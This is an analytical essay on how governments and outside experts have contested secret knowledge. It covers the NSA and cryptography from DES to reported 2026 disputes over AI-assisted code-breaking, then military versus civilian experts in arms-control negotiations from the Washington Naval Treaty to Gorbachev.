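In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency that later became NIST, asked for a cipher to protect unclassified data in government and business. IBM submitted one. The Bureau had little expertise in cryptography, so it asked the NSA to assess the design. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became a federal standard in 1977.

Outsiders worried about DES's short key and its S-boxes. The key was only 56 bits long, while IBM's earlier cipher had used 128. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford, calculated that a $20 million machine could try every possible key in about a day. The S-boxes are eight tables that scramble the data in each of the cipher's 16 rounds. IBM would not explain how it had chosen them, and critics suspected that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness.

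In 1990 the Israeli academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and follows how the difference changes from round to round. If some output differences appear more often than chance would predict, they reveal parts of the key. The method broke several ciphers fairly easily, but against full DES it needed about 2^47 chosen messages, far too many to be practical. When Biham and Shamir replaced DES's S-boxes with random tables, the cipher became much weaker.

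Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the IBM team, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). IBM had known about the attack by 1974 and designed the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the company kept its design criteria secret, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

The critics were right that the key was too short but wrong about the S-boxes, which the designers had strengthened against an attack they kept secret. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Anyone could count the possible keys and estimate the cost of trying them, but outsiders could not check the S-boxes without knowing about the secret attack.

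The NSA's lead also had limits. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published another attack, linear cryptanalysis. The S-boxes offered no special protection against it, which suggests that their designers didn't know about it. IBM had also found differential cryptanalysis through its own research, so even in 1974 the NSA's monopoly partly depended on IBM agreeing to keep the technique secret.

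### A British secret that academics rediscovered

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, wrote an internal paper arguing that sharing a key beforehand was unnecessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ shared the idea with the NSA but did not tell the public until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

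Diffie and Hellman reached the same idea without any of this. Diffie had spent much of the early 1970s travelling around the United States looking for people who would talk to him about cryptography. In November 1976 he and Hellman published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which introduced public-key cryptography to the world.

Their method starts with two public numbers, a prime p and a base g. One person picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The other picks a secret b and sends the remainder for g^b. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret and divides by p again. Both end up with the remainder for g^(ab), which they can use as a key. With p = 23, g = 5 and secrets of 4 and 3, they send each other 4 and 10, and both arrive at 18. An eavesdropper sees the 4 and the 10 but has to work backwards to find a secret exponent.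 This is easy with such small numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to do it on ordinary computers for well-chosen primes hundreds of digits long.

Williamson had found essentially the same method two years earlier. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT invented RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers and closely resembles what Cocks had found. Outside researchers therefore ended the secret within two to seven years, depending on which GCHQ discovery one counts from. GCHQ gained little from its head start because it hardly used the idea. Ellis later told Diffie that the academics had done much more with it.

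### The Meyer letter and the admiral's appeal

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published much of the new work. He warned that publishing cryptographic research or discussing it at international meetings could violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These arms export rules covered cryptographic equipment and technical information about it, as well as weapons. Meyer signed as a private member of the IEEE, but reporters soon found that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own.

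The letter caused some alarm. MIT temporarily stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper to people who had asked for it. Hellman and two of his students were to present papers at a symposium at Cornell University that October. Stanford's lawyers told him the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman read the students' papers himself while they stood beside him. Nobody prosecuted any of them.

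In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, concluded that using the arms rules to stop researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional as the rules stood. Officials did not publicize the opinion, and most researchers learned of it only after a congressional hearing in 1980. Also in 1978, the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications, one from George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and one from a group of inventors in Seattle who had designed a voice scrambler. It withdrew both orders within months, after publicity and protests.

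Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, was the first in that post to argue his case in public. In a speech in January 1979, he said that open research could help foreign governments protect their communications from the NSA and attack American ones. He wanted a dialogue with academics, and he thought the government might need new legal powers over what they published.

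His best argument for restraint would have been an example of a published paper that had caused the NSA to lose an intelligence source, but he couldn't show anyone such an example because any that existed was classified.

### How voluntary review worked

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group in 1980. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send the NSA their papers on cryptography before publication. If the NSA thought a paper would harm national security, it would ask for changes or a delay and explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The committee could only advise,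 and the author would make the final decision.

Davida dissented. He argued that restraints would damage research on protecting civilian data, which more and more people needed, and that the NSA had not shown any harm that would justify them.

The NSA asked for few changes, and the system faded during the 1980s. It was weak partly because it relied on authors' cooperation. Cryptographers had started an annual conference in Santa Barbara in 1981 and soon had their own international association, so their careers depended much more on colleagues' opinions than on the NSA's. The agency had some influence through funding. In 1980 the National Science Foundation, which funds much academic research in the United States, told Adleman that the NSA would pay for part of his grant. He objected to taking money from an intelligence agency, and the Foundation eventually funded the work itself.

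An episode in 1989 shows how little the NSA could achieve by then by refusing to clear a paper. Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, had designed new ciphers at Xerox. The company showed his paper to the NSA and agreed not to publish it when the agency asked. But copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and one copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

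### Banks, browsers and the Clipper chip

Commercial demand did more than academic independence to spread knowledge of cryptography. Banks adopted DES for transfers and cash machines. In the mid-1980s the NSA tried to replace it with secret ciphers in sealed hardware, but banks had already invested in DES and had to exchange messages with foreign banks that could not buy the new equipment. The Bureau of Standards renewed DES in 1988. Software companies hired cryptographers, and after 1994 every browser maker needed encryption to protect credit card numbers. By then, cryptographers could have good careers outside the NSA.

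In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried to use this demand to keep access for the police. It announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. With every call, the chip also sent a 128-bit block containing its serial number, a 16-bit checksum and the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Officers with a warrant could use the block to identify the chip, collect the two halves of its key and listen in. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call if the block was missing or invalid.

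The government invited five outside cryptographers to examine Skipjack under secrecy rules, and they found no significant weakness. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, examined the rest of the system, using prototype cards that applied the same scheme to computers. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), he pointed out that a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could feed random blocks to a card until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The receiving chip would then accept the message, but the block would be useless to the police.

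The delay made the trick awkward for a live phone call, so Blaze's finding did not make Clipper useless. But it showed that the NSA had made an elementary mistake in the one feature that justified the scheme, and that one outsider with a sample could find it. Clipper would probably have failed commercially anyway, because few companies wanted a product whose keys the US government held, and foreign customers had even less reason to buy one. Within months of the NSA declassifying Skipjack in 1998, academics found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds. The full cipher remained unbroken, but academics could by then analyse the NSA's work at close to the agency's own level.

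The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed US cryptography policy as a whole in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Thirteen of the sixteen committee members accepted security clearances and heard the secret arguments. They concluded that the public could debate cryptography policy reasonably well without the classified material. Their conclusion gives some reason to doubt the claim that outsiders would change their minds if they knew what officials knew.

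### The courts and the export rules

Export controls were the government's last strong tool. Americans could still use encryption at home, but the controls weakened domestic products too, because companies disliked maintaining a separate version with keys short enough to export. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook with printed source code for several ciphers, but refused to allow a disk with the same code.

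Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper about it. The State Department told him he would need a licence. He sued in 1995 with help from the EFF. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A federal appeals court agreed, two to one, in May 1999. That autumn it withdrew the opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing.

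The new rules, which took effect in January 2000, let companies sell mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a one-time technical review. They also let people post public source code online if they notified the government. Bernstein's suit had made the old rules look legally fragile, but it produced no nationally binding final judgment, and commercial pressure seems to have mattered more. A survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999, so the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from foreigners. A bill to loosen the rules also had more than 250 sponsors in the House of Representatives.

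Later that year NIST chose a replacement for DES, a cipher designed by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It had won an open competition in which cryptographers from around the world attacked one another's designs. The NSA was one reviewer among many, and in 2003 it approved the cipher for top-secret information. The agency may still have known things nobody else did, but it no longer decided alone whether a cipher was good enough.

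### What Claude found in HAWK

NIST used the same open method to choose post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. One candidate, a digital signature scheme called HAWK, had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* on 28 July 2026. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength in bits. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so this was a serious loss. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

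Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did no harm and probably prevented future harm. The attack also showed that cryptanalysis, which academics had spent decades learning from scratch, no longer required a team of specialists.

On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards that NIST had already approved. The attack would need a quantum computer, and independent cryptographers called it impractical. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the company had shown the work to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing it. Another discovery, which the companies did not publish, caused more alarm.

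### The request to pause

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call for faster migration.

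The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. It also cites a report in The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that could break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

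Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued their own joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not mention a request to pause, but defended their testing and argued against slowing legitimate research.

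The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked them to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Reuters, also on 6 December, reported that all three had paused. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays the Reuters account that Anthropic had held off since October and Google since November. Anthropic still published its papers on the post-quantum standards at the end of November, so the pause either did not cover finished work or was less complete than the sources suggested.

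Reuters also described rules the NSA was considering. People doing sensitive AI-driven work on cryptography would need government security clearances, and the agency would get a first look at significant code-breaking results. Commercial users would face limits on using AI to find weaknesses in ciphers.

The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies targeting "their models, research, and people", as quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). The reply stopped short of a denial because, as *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes, the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

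### From reviewing papers to stopping research

The 1981 review system applied to publication. A professor could study anything and only had to send the NSA a copy of the paper at the end. In 2026 the NSA reportedly asked companies not to do the research except through a team it would work with. This is a much larger request, although it covers far fewer people.

In 1981, authors kept control of their papers and usually published them, so the whole field could soon judge the results. Only the companies, the government and a few people they have briefed have access to the 2026 findings. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been told about something that was "a big deal" but could not give details. According to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic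 curves, another widely used method, could be at risk. But the Financial Times cited two people who said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version that protects most websites.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government have identified the affected standards, or said whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. The resulting speculation did harm. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell below $52,000 that week. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, quote a US official telling people not to hoard food.

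Reproducing the work is harder than it was in 1981, when a good mathematician could follow a paper by hand, because the companies used unreleased models and are withholding their methods. But two of them found weaknesses independently within months of each other, much as Cocks and the MIT group had reached the same idea, and the HAWK attack cost less than one engineer's salary. The NSA has been running its own AI-driven tests of cryptographic standards, according to the New York Times. The agency's public warning also revealed to every other capable laboratory that there was something to find, just as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* had confirmed Morland's article.

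The NSA has much more leverage over AI companies than it had over professors. Inman could appeal to patriotism, hint at legislation and influence some grants, but the Justice Department had already told the government that it could not simply ban publication. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages after the White House asked for a delay. A company that has seen this may not treat a request from the NSA as entirely voluntary, particularly when the agency has an unpublicised role in reviewing its next model.

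The NSA needs the companies too. In April it was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was calling the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA therefore faces the competence–control trade-off fairly directly. Requiring security clearances would give it more control but exclude most researchers who are not US citizens, and some of the rest would refuse to apply.

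Bernstein's argument probably would not help a company that wanted to resist. He wanted to publish, and the courts that sided with him treated his code as speech. Running a model to search for an attack looks less like speech, and a company that agrees to stop has nothing to challenge in court.

### Whether the request was justified

The case for a pause starts with how long it takes to replace a cipher. A manufacturer can often send out a fix for an ordinary software bug within days, but a weakness in the mathematics lasts until everybody has moved to a different method. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their migration in the first half of 2027, but Matishak and Martin report that US agencies have until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and 2035 for the rest. If an attack leaked in 2027, most of the world would still be unprotected. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted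 traffic in the hope of reading it later.

The other concern is theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to crack encryption. China cannot steal research that nobody has done, and the companies are responsible for their own security. On this view, a temporary halt in one narrow field is a precaution with few drawbacks.

The companies answer that other countries have laboratories too. They cite the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, made the objection in a headline, "No way to maintain a monopoly over math". The history mostly supports this objection. GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret for 27 years, but academics needed only a few years to find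 it. Differential cryptanalysis supports the NSA's case better, since academics published it at least 16 years after IBM discovered it. But very few people outside government were looking for it in 1974, whereas several companies and governments now have the models and a reason to look.

A pause could also hurt the defence. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many capable people have tried and failed to break it. The NSA wants everyone to move quickly to the post-quantum standards, which are younger and less tested than the methods they replace. The HAWK attack came from the kind of research that a broad pause would stop. If ML-KEM has a similar flaw, it would be much better to learn of it before the migration than after.

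Headlines have overstated the disagreement between the companies and the NSA. Anthropic and OpenAI have themselves restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and started adding safeguards to stop their models from helping users attack common ciphers. The companies and the NSA still disagree about whether the search should continue and who should see the results first. Delay would help a lot if foreign laboratories are a year or more behind and defenders use the time to migrate, but little if those laboratories are only a few months behind. Nobody has published evidence on how far behind they are, and the NSA may have the same problem Inman had, of knowing more about this than it can say.

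The proposed first look is harder to defend than the pause. The NSA protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones, so it can benefit when a weakness goes unfixed. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that a random number generator the NSA had promoted could contain a back door, and NIST withdrew it in 2014 after documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, deepened the suspicion. An agency with this record would need someone independent to decide when a finding goes to the people who can fix it. The 1981 system had an appeals committee with a majority from outside the NSA, but none has been reported for the 2026 proposals. The clearance and first-look rules, as reported, also have no end date. A short pause on attacks against the older ciphers, with continued testing of the new standards and an end date tied to the 2027 migration, would address most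 of the NSA's stated worry.

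## Military and civilian experts in arms negotiations

Diplomats who negotiate over weapons usually depend on their own armed forces for the facts. Officers know how many weapons the country has, how well they work and what it would lose by giving some up. Officers can also choose the unit of comparison and decide what the country "needs", which limits what a minister can offer. Civilian leaders have worked around this dependence by negotiating over something that anyone can count, bringing in rival experts, and learning about their own country's weapons from the other side.

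### How Hughes set aside the admirals' figures

In July 1921 President Harding invited the main naval powers to a conference in Washington on limiting their fleets. Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State and a former Supreme Court judge, asked the Navy for a "yardstick" for comparing the fleets. The request went to the General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the Secretary of the Navy. Braisted (1991) writes in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* that the officers were fairly sure Japan would join Britain in any war Britain fought against the United States, and wanted a fleet to match. They proposed that the three countries keep building until the American and British battle fleets reached 1,000,000 tons each and the Japanese fleet reached 600,000.

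Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, saw that a plan based on naval needs would be, as he later wrote, "not a limitation of armaments for the United States but an increase". According to Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, Roosevelt turned to Captain William Pratt, whom he considered the ablest naval statesman. Together they came up with the idea of taking each navy's existing strength as the basis and stopping there.

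This spared Hughes an argument he would probably have lost. He could not easily have shown that the admirals were wrong about a war with Britain and Japan, but using existing tonnage made their forecast irrelevant. Existing tonnage was also easy to check. The plan covered capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), which took years to build in shipyards many people could see, and naval yearbooks listed them.

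Hughes announced the plan at the opening session in November. The Spectator (1921) reported that the three countries would build no capital ships for ten years and scrap 66, leaving Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. The historical encyclopedia 1914-1918-online calls his ratio an "anchor" for the talks because the other delegations then had to bargain from his numbers. According to EBSCO, the final limits were slightly higher than he had proposed.

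| Capital-ship tonnage | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Board's proposal | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | – | – |
| Hughes's opening proposal | 500,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 | – | – |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |

The treaty fixed a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies and about 1.67 each for France and Italy. Japan had wanted 7 tons for every 10 American ones. It accepted 6 after the others let it keep a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, and the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The General Board had opposed any such promise because the fleet would need those bases to fight in the western Pacific. This was a serious military objection, but the diplomats accepted the limit on fortifications to secure the ratio.

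### What tonnage did not measure

Hughes had also proposed tonnage limits for smaller ships, but the conference did not adopt them. Britain wanted freedom to build cruisers to protect its trade routes. It also wanted to abolish submarines, and Lord Lee, the head of the Admiralty, pointed out that the American limit of 90,000 tons would let the major powers enlarge their submarine fleets. France would not accept a lower limit. Roosevelt decided to secure the agreement on capital ships and give up on limiting submarines. The treaty therefore limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, and it left destroyers and submarines largely unrestricted.

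The treaty also left aircraft unrestricted. It limited aircraft carriers, but a committee of experts at the conference concluded that limits on the planes themselves would not be effective, since a country could convert civilian ones. The United States and Japan each turned unfinished capital ships into carriers, and two decades later carriers and their aircraft decided the main battles of the Pacific war. Hughes's measure covered what most naval officers in 1921 considered the core of sea power, so better technical advice might not have helped him much.

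Competition moved to cruisers within a few years. By 1927 Britain was building thirteen of the largest type allowed, Japan was building or planning eight, and the United States had started two. The three countries met in Geneva that summer to extend the limits but failed to agree. Britain said it needed at least seventy cruisers, which Admiral Hilary Jones, a US delegate, calculated would total 600,000 tons, twice what the General Board had recommended. Even comparing fleets by weight required knowing how each country measured it. The British also revealed that they had been measuring their battleships in "legend" tons instead of the treaty's standard tons. In standard tons they had about 604,000, so the real ratio was closer to 6:5:3.

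The next attempt was a formula for converting the tonnage of small cruisers into an equivalent tonnage of large ones, based on age and guns. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun because it fired faster. He thought a cruiser kept 60 per cent of its value at the end of its twenty-year life, while the General Board said 50. The formula helped restart talks, and the three countries agreed on cruiser limits in London in 1930. But President Hoover had to ask naval officers for the numbers in it, which gave them back much of the influence that Hughes had denied them in 1921.

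### The League's officers and its mixed commission

The League of Nations set up the Permanent Advisory Commission in May 1920 as its own body of military advisers. Governments appointed serving officers to it, so each member was in effect advising on the disarmament of the government that employed him.

Later that year Britain asked the League to study poison gas. According to *League of Nations*, an online history of chemical warfare, the officers reported after five months that gas was "fundamentally cruel", but no crueller than other ways of fighting if armies used it only against combatants. They called its use on civilians barbarous. One member added that banning peacetime research and stockpiling would put countries that obeyed the ban at a disadvantage, since others would inevitably use gas. The League's Council rejected the findings and denounced gas warfare outright.

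The officers had some evidence for their comparison of gas with other weapons. In the First World War, about 2 per cent of American gas casualties died, compared with roughly a quarter of the soldiers wounded by other weapons. But the officers had compared the weapons' effects on a battlefield, and much of the public was worried about gas attacks on cities.

In 1921 the League added a Temporary Mixed Commission, in which politicians, economists, employers and trade unionists sat with a minority of officers. The civilians did not take instructions from their governments. The commission consulted university scientists about gas, and its 1924 report emphasized what chemical attacks could do to civilians. It also warned that ordinary chemical factories could quickly switch to making gas. The scientists addressed the danger to civilians, which the officers had no particular reason to raise, and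 did not refute the officers' claim about combatants. In 1925 governments agreed to ban the use of gas in war.

The mixed commission did worse when it tried to copy Hughes. In 1922 one of its members, Lord Esher, proposed limiting peacetime armies in units of 30,000 men, with six units for France, four each for Italy and Poland, and three for Britain. Officers objected that a count of serving soldiers left out reserves, training and equipment, and the plan failed. The officers were protecting their armies, but they were right that the strength of 30,000 men depends on how well they are trained and equipped. Counting battleships had worked better because a battleship is itself a large part of the power it represents.

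The commission's civilians also had no independent source of facts. They could disagree with the officers, but they had to rely on whatever governments chose to disclose. *The Administrative Anatomy of Failure* (Ikonomou, 2021) studies the League's own disarmament staff, which had eleven people in April 1923, three of them secretaries from the armed forces. The great powers gave this office less freedom than other parts of the League's administration, and it soon did little except produce information. Ikonomou argues that this information was an unreliable basis for negotiations and gave the public unrealistic hopes.

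### The fight over missile defence

By the late 1960s the United States had many civilian weapons experts, because the government had employed them as advisers for two decades. Since 1960 the Army had wanted to deploy anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought they would waste money and speed up the arms race. President Johnson overruled him in 1967, partly because he feared Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap". McNamara then announced Sentinel, a small system meant to stop the few missiles that China might eventually have.

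Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and Hans Bethe argued against the Sentinel missile defence system in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Their case depended on physics that any scientist could check. Sentinel's long-range interceptors would meet warheads above the atmosphere, where a light balloon travels exactly like a heavy warhead, so an attacker could overwhelm the defence with decoys. A country able to build intercontinental missiles could probably build the decoys too. The attacker could also scatter wire to confuse the radar, or explode a warhead at high altitude to blind it. Lower down, air resistance separates light decoys from warheads, but the short-range interceptors that worked there could each protect only a small area.

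Other scientists worked on a simpler issue, the location of the bases. *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, recounts that by early summer 1968 a University of Washington researcher named Mack had found that at least seven of the first ten announced sites were very close to population centres. His congressman put the report in the *Congressional Record*. Critics called the bases "megaton magnets", and people who had no opinion about decoys didn't want nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes.

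President Nixon's administration halted Sentinel and in March 1969 replaced it with Safeguard. The new system used mostly the same equipment but moved it away from cities, and its first two sites would defend silos for Minuteman missiles, part of the US nuclear deterrent. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) uses the Nixon archives to follow the fight in Congress. Congressional committees had previously relied on the Pentagon and other government experts for advice on weapons, but from 6 March they also heard from outside scientists, many of them hostile to the plan. The leading opponents included every former presidential science adviser and several people who had run Pentagon research.

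The White House considered using its control of information in the ABM debate. Patrick Buchanan, an adviser to Nixon, pointed out that no opponent could compete with the Defense Department, "with its thousands of secrets tucked away". He suggested releasing selected intelligence at the crucial moment in the debate to embarrass Senator Edward Kennedy. Alexander Haig, a general on the White House staff, warned that such a campaign would alienate informed people. The administration also looked for scientists who would support its position. In April Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, sent a colleague a memo entitled "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM", which named scientists who "probably" favoured the system.

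*Time* reported that $759.1 million was at stake, out of a military bill of more than $20 billion. On 6 August the Senate split 50–50 on Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew's casting vote saved it. In *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, Doty (1972) considered the public debate more intense and bitter than any previous debate about a weapon.

### What officials believed in private

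The archives show that many insiders shared the critics' doubts. A few days before Nixon announced Safeguard, Kissinger told him that the administration could claim only that the system would work against surprise attacks on bombers, accidental launches, early Chinese attacks and very limited attacks on Minuteman. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, reported his expert committee's view that the system "can't really do the job". By January 1970 Kissinger was hearing that the Army's own missile-defence agency expected little from Safeguard, and one Army analysis estimated that the first phase would save only 20 Minuteman missiles in an all-out attack.

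In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the administration that Safeguard would meet its specifications but that its contribution to military missions would be "very slight". One reason was that each site depended on a single large, vulnerable radar, because the Army had asked for two and been refused. Safeguard's components passed their tests, so an official could truthfully report good technical progress on a system that few of the experts expected to do its job. The outside scientists therefore gave senators a more accurate picture than the Pentagon alone would have.

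They were less reliable on whether Minuteman needed defending. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist who opposed Safeguard, calculated that about a quarter of the missiles would survive a Soviet attack. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who supported it, put the figure at 5 per cent. In 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America largely sided with Wohlstetter and criticised the opponents' analysis. Senators had to vote without being able to settle such a dispute themselves. Rival experts can expose weak official claims, but legislators must still decide which experts to trust.

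The critics also got much of their knowledge from the government. Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* describes Garwin as a government adviser who became a prominent public opponent of the programme. Bethe had similar experience. Cryptographers outside the NSA had mostly lacked access to government knowledge.

Safeguard became operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down. It had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

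### Soviet diplomats and American numbers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. Soviet officials had no Senate hearings to turn to for information. At one session Vladimir Semenov, who led the Soviet team and had been a deputy foreign minister for a decade, confused the American Minuteman missile with the far bigger Soviet SS-9. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer there, interrupted to correct him. Allison (1974) reports in *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* that Ogarkov then urged an American delegate to stop discussing Soviet hardware in such detail, because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues".

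Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington for most of the Cold War, described the same problem at a conference in 1994. *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994) contains the transcript. He said the Soviet side never offered a figure for its own nuclear weapons, but waited for the Americans to give one and then said yes or no, sometimes adding or subtracting a little. In another part of the discussion, which the National Security Archive has published, Dobrynin recalled that diplomats even used Western names for Soviet weapons. He called one bomber the Backfire in his telegrams because he did not know its Russian name. He once tried to get the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to arrange for negotiators to see bombers at a factory or airfield, but secrecy made this impossible.

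Dobrynin admitted to exaggerating a little, and he praised the way officers and diplomats worked together in Geneva. He also overstated the point about numbers, since the SALT II treaty of 1979 came with an agreed list of forces in which the Soviet Union declared, for example, 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles. But his account fits Allison's, and it explains how ignorance narrowed the diplomats' choices. If a general said that a particular missile had to be excluded, Dobrynin had no argument against it. The diplomats mostly compared totals and held out for equality, because they did not know enough to judge which concessions would give up little.

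Soviet diplomats could learn from American figures roughly what weapons their own country had, but not how well the weapons worked or what Soviet generals planned to do with them. The figures also came from an adversary with its own reasons for choosing what to count. Dobrynin remembered starting to feel, almost without noticing, that the Americans knew more about Soviet forces than he did.

### Gorbachev's civilian analysts

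Dobrynin became a secretary of the Communist Party in 1986, a year after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and joined high-level discussions on arms. He found that "the military just impressed on us that they had all the knowledge". Gorbachev wanted large arms cuts and needed somebody who could tell him they were safe.

He found such people in the Academy of Sciences, including physicists such as Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, and analysts at institutes that studied the United States and world politics. Many had spent years talking to American scientists at conferences. Because the defence ministry published almost nothing, the analysts often took their figures on Soviet forces from Western reference books.

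Their work on missile defence was especially useful to Gorbachev. In 1983 President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to stop missiles partly from space, and some Soviet officials and weapons designers wanted to build an equivalent. Velikhov and Sagdeev's group argued that the Soviet Union could defeat such a system much more cheaply with decoys and other countermeasures, as Garwin and Bethe had argued about Sentinel. If so, Gorbachev did not need to match the programme or make every arms agreement depend on stopping it. In February 1987 he dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles, and in December he and Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate them.

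The analysts then moved on to conventional forces and argued that the army was much larger than defence required. Generals replied that civilians did not have the facts, which was often true because the generals withheld them. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops. The following year the government published a military budget of 77.3 billion roubles, nearly four times the figure it had previously admitted.

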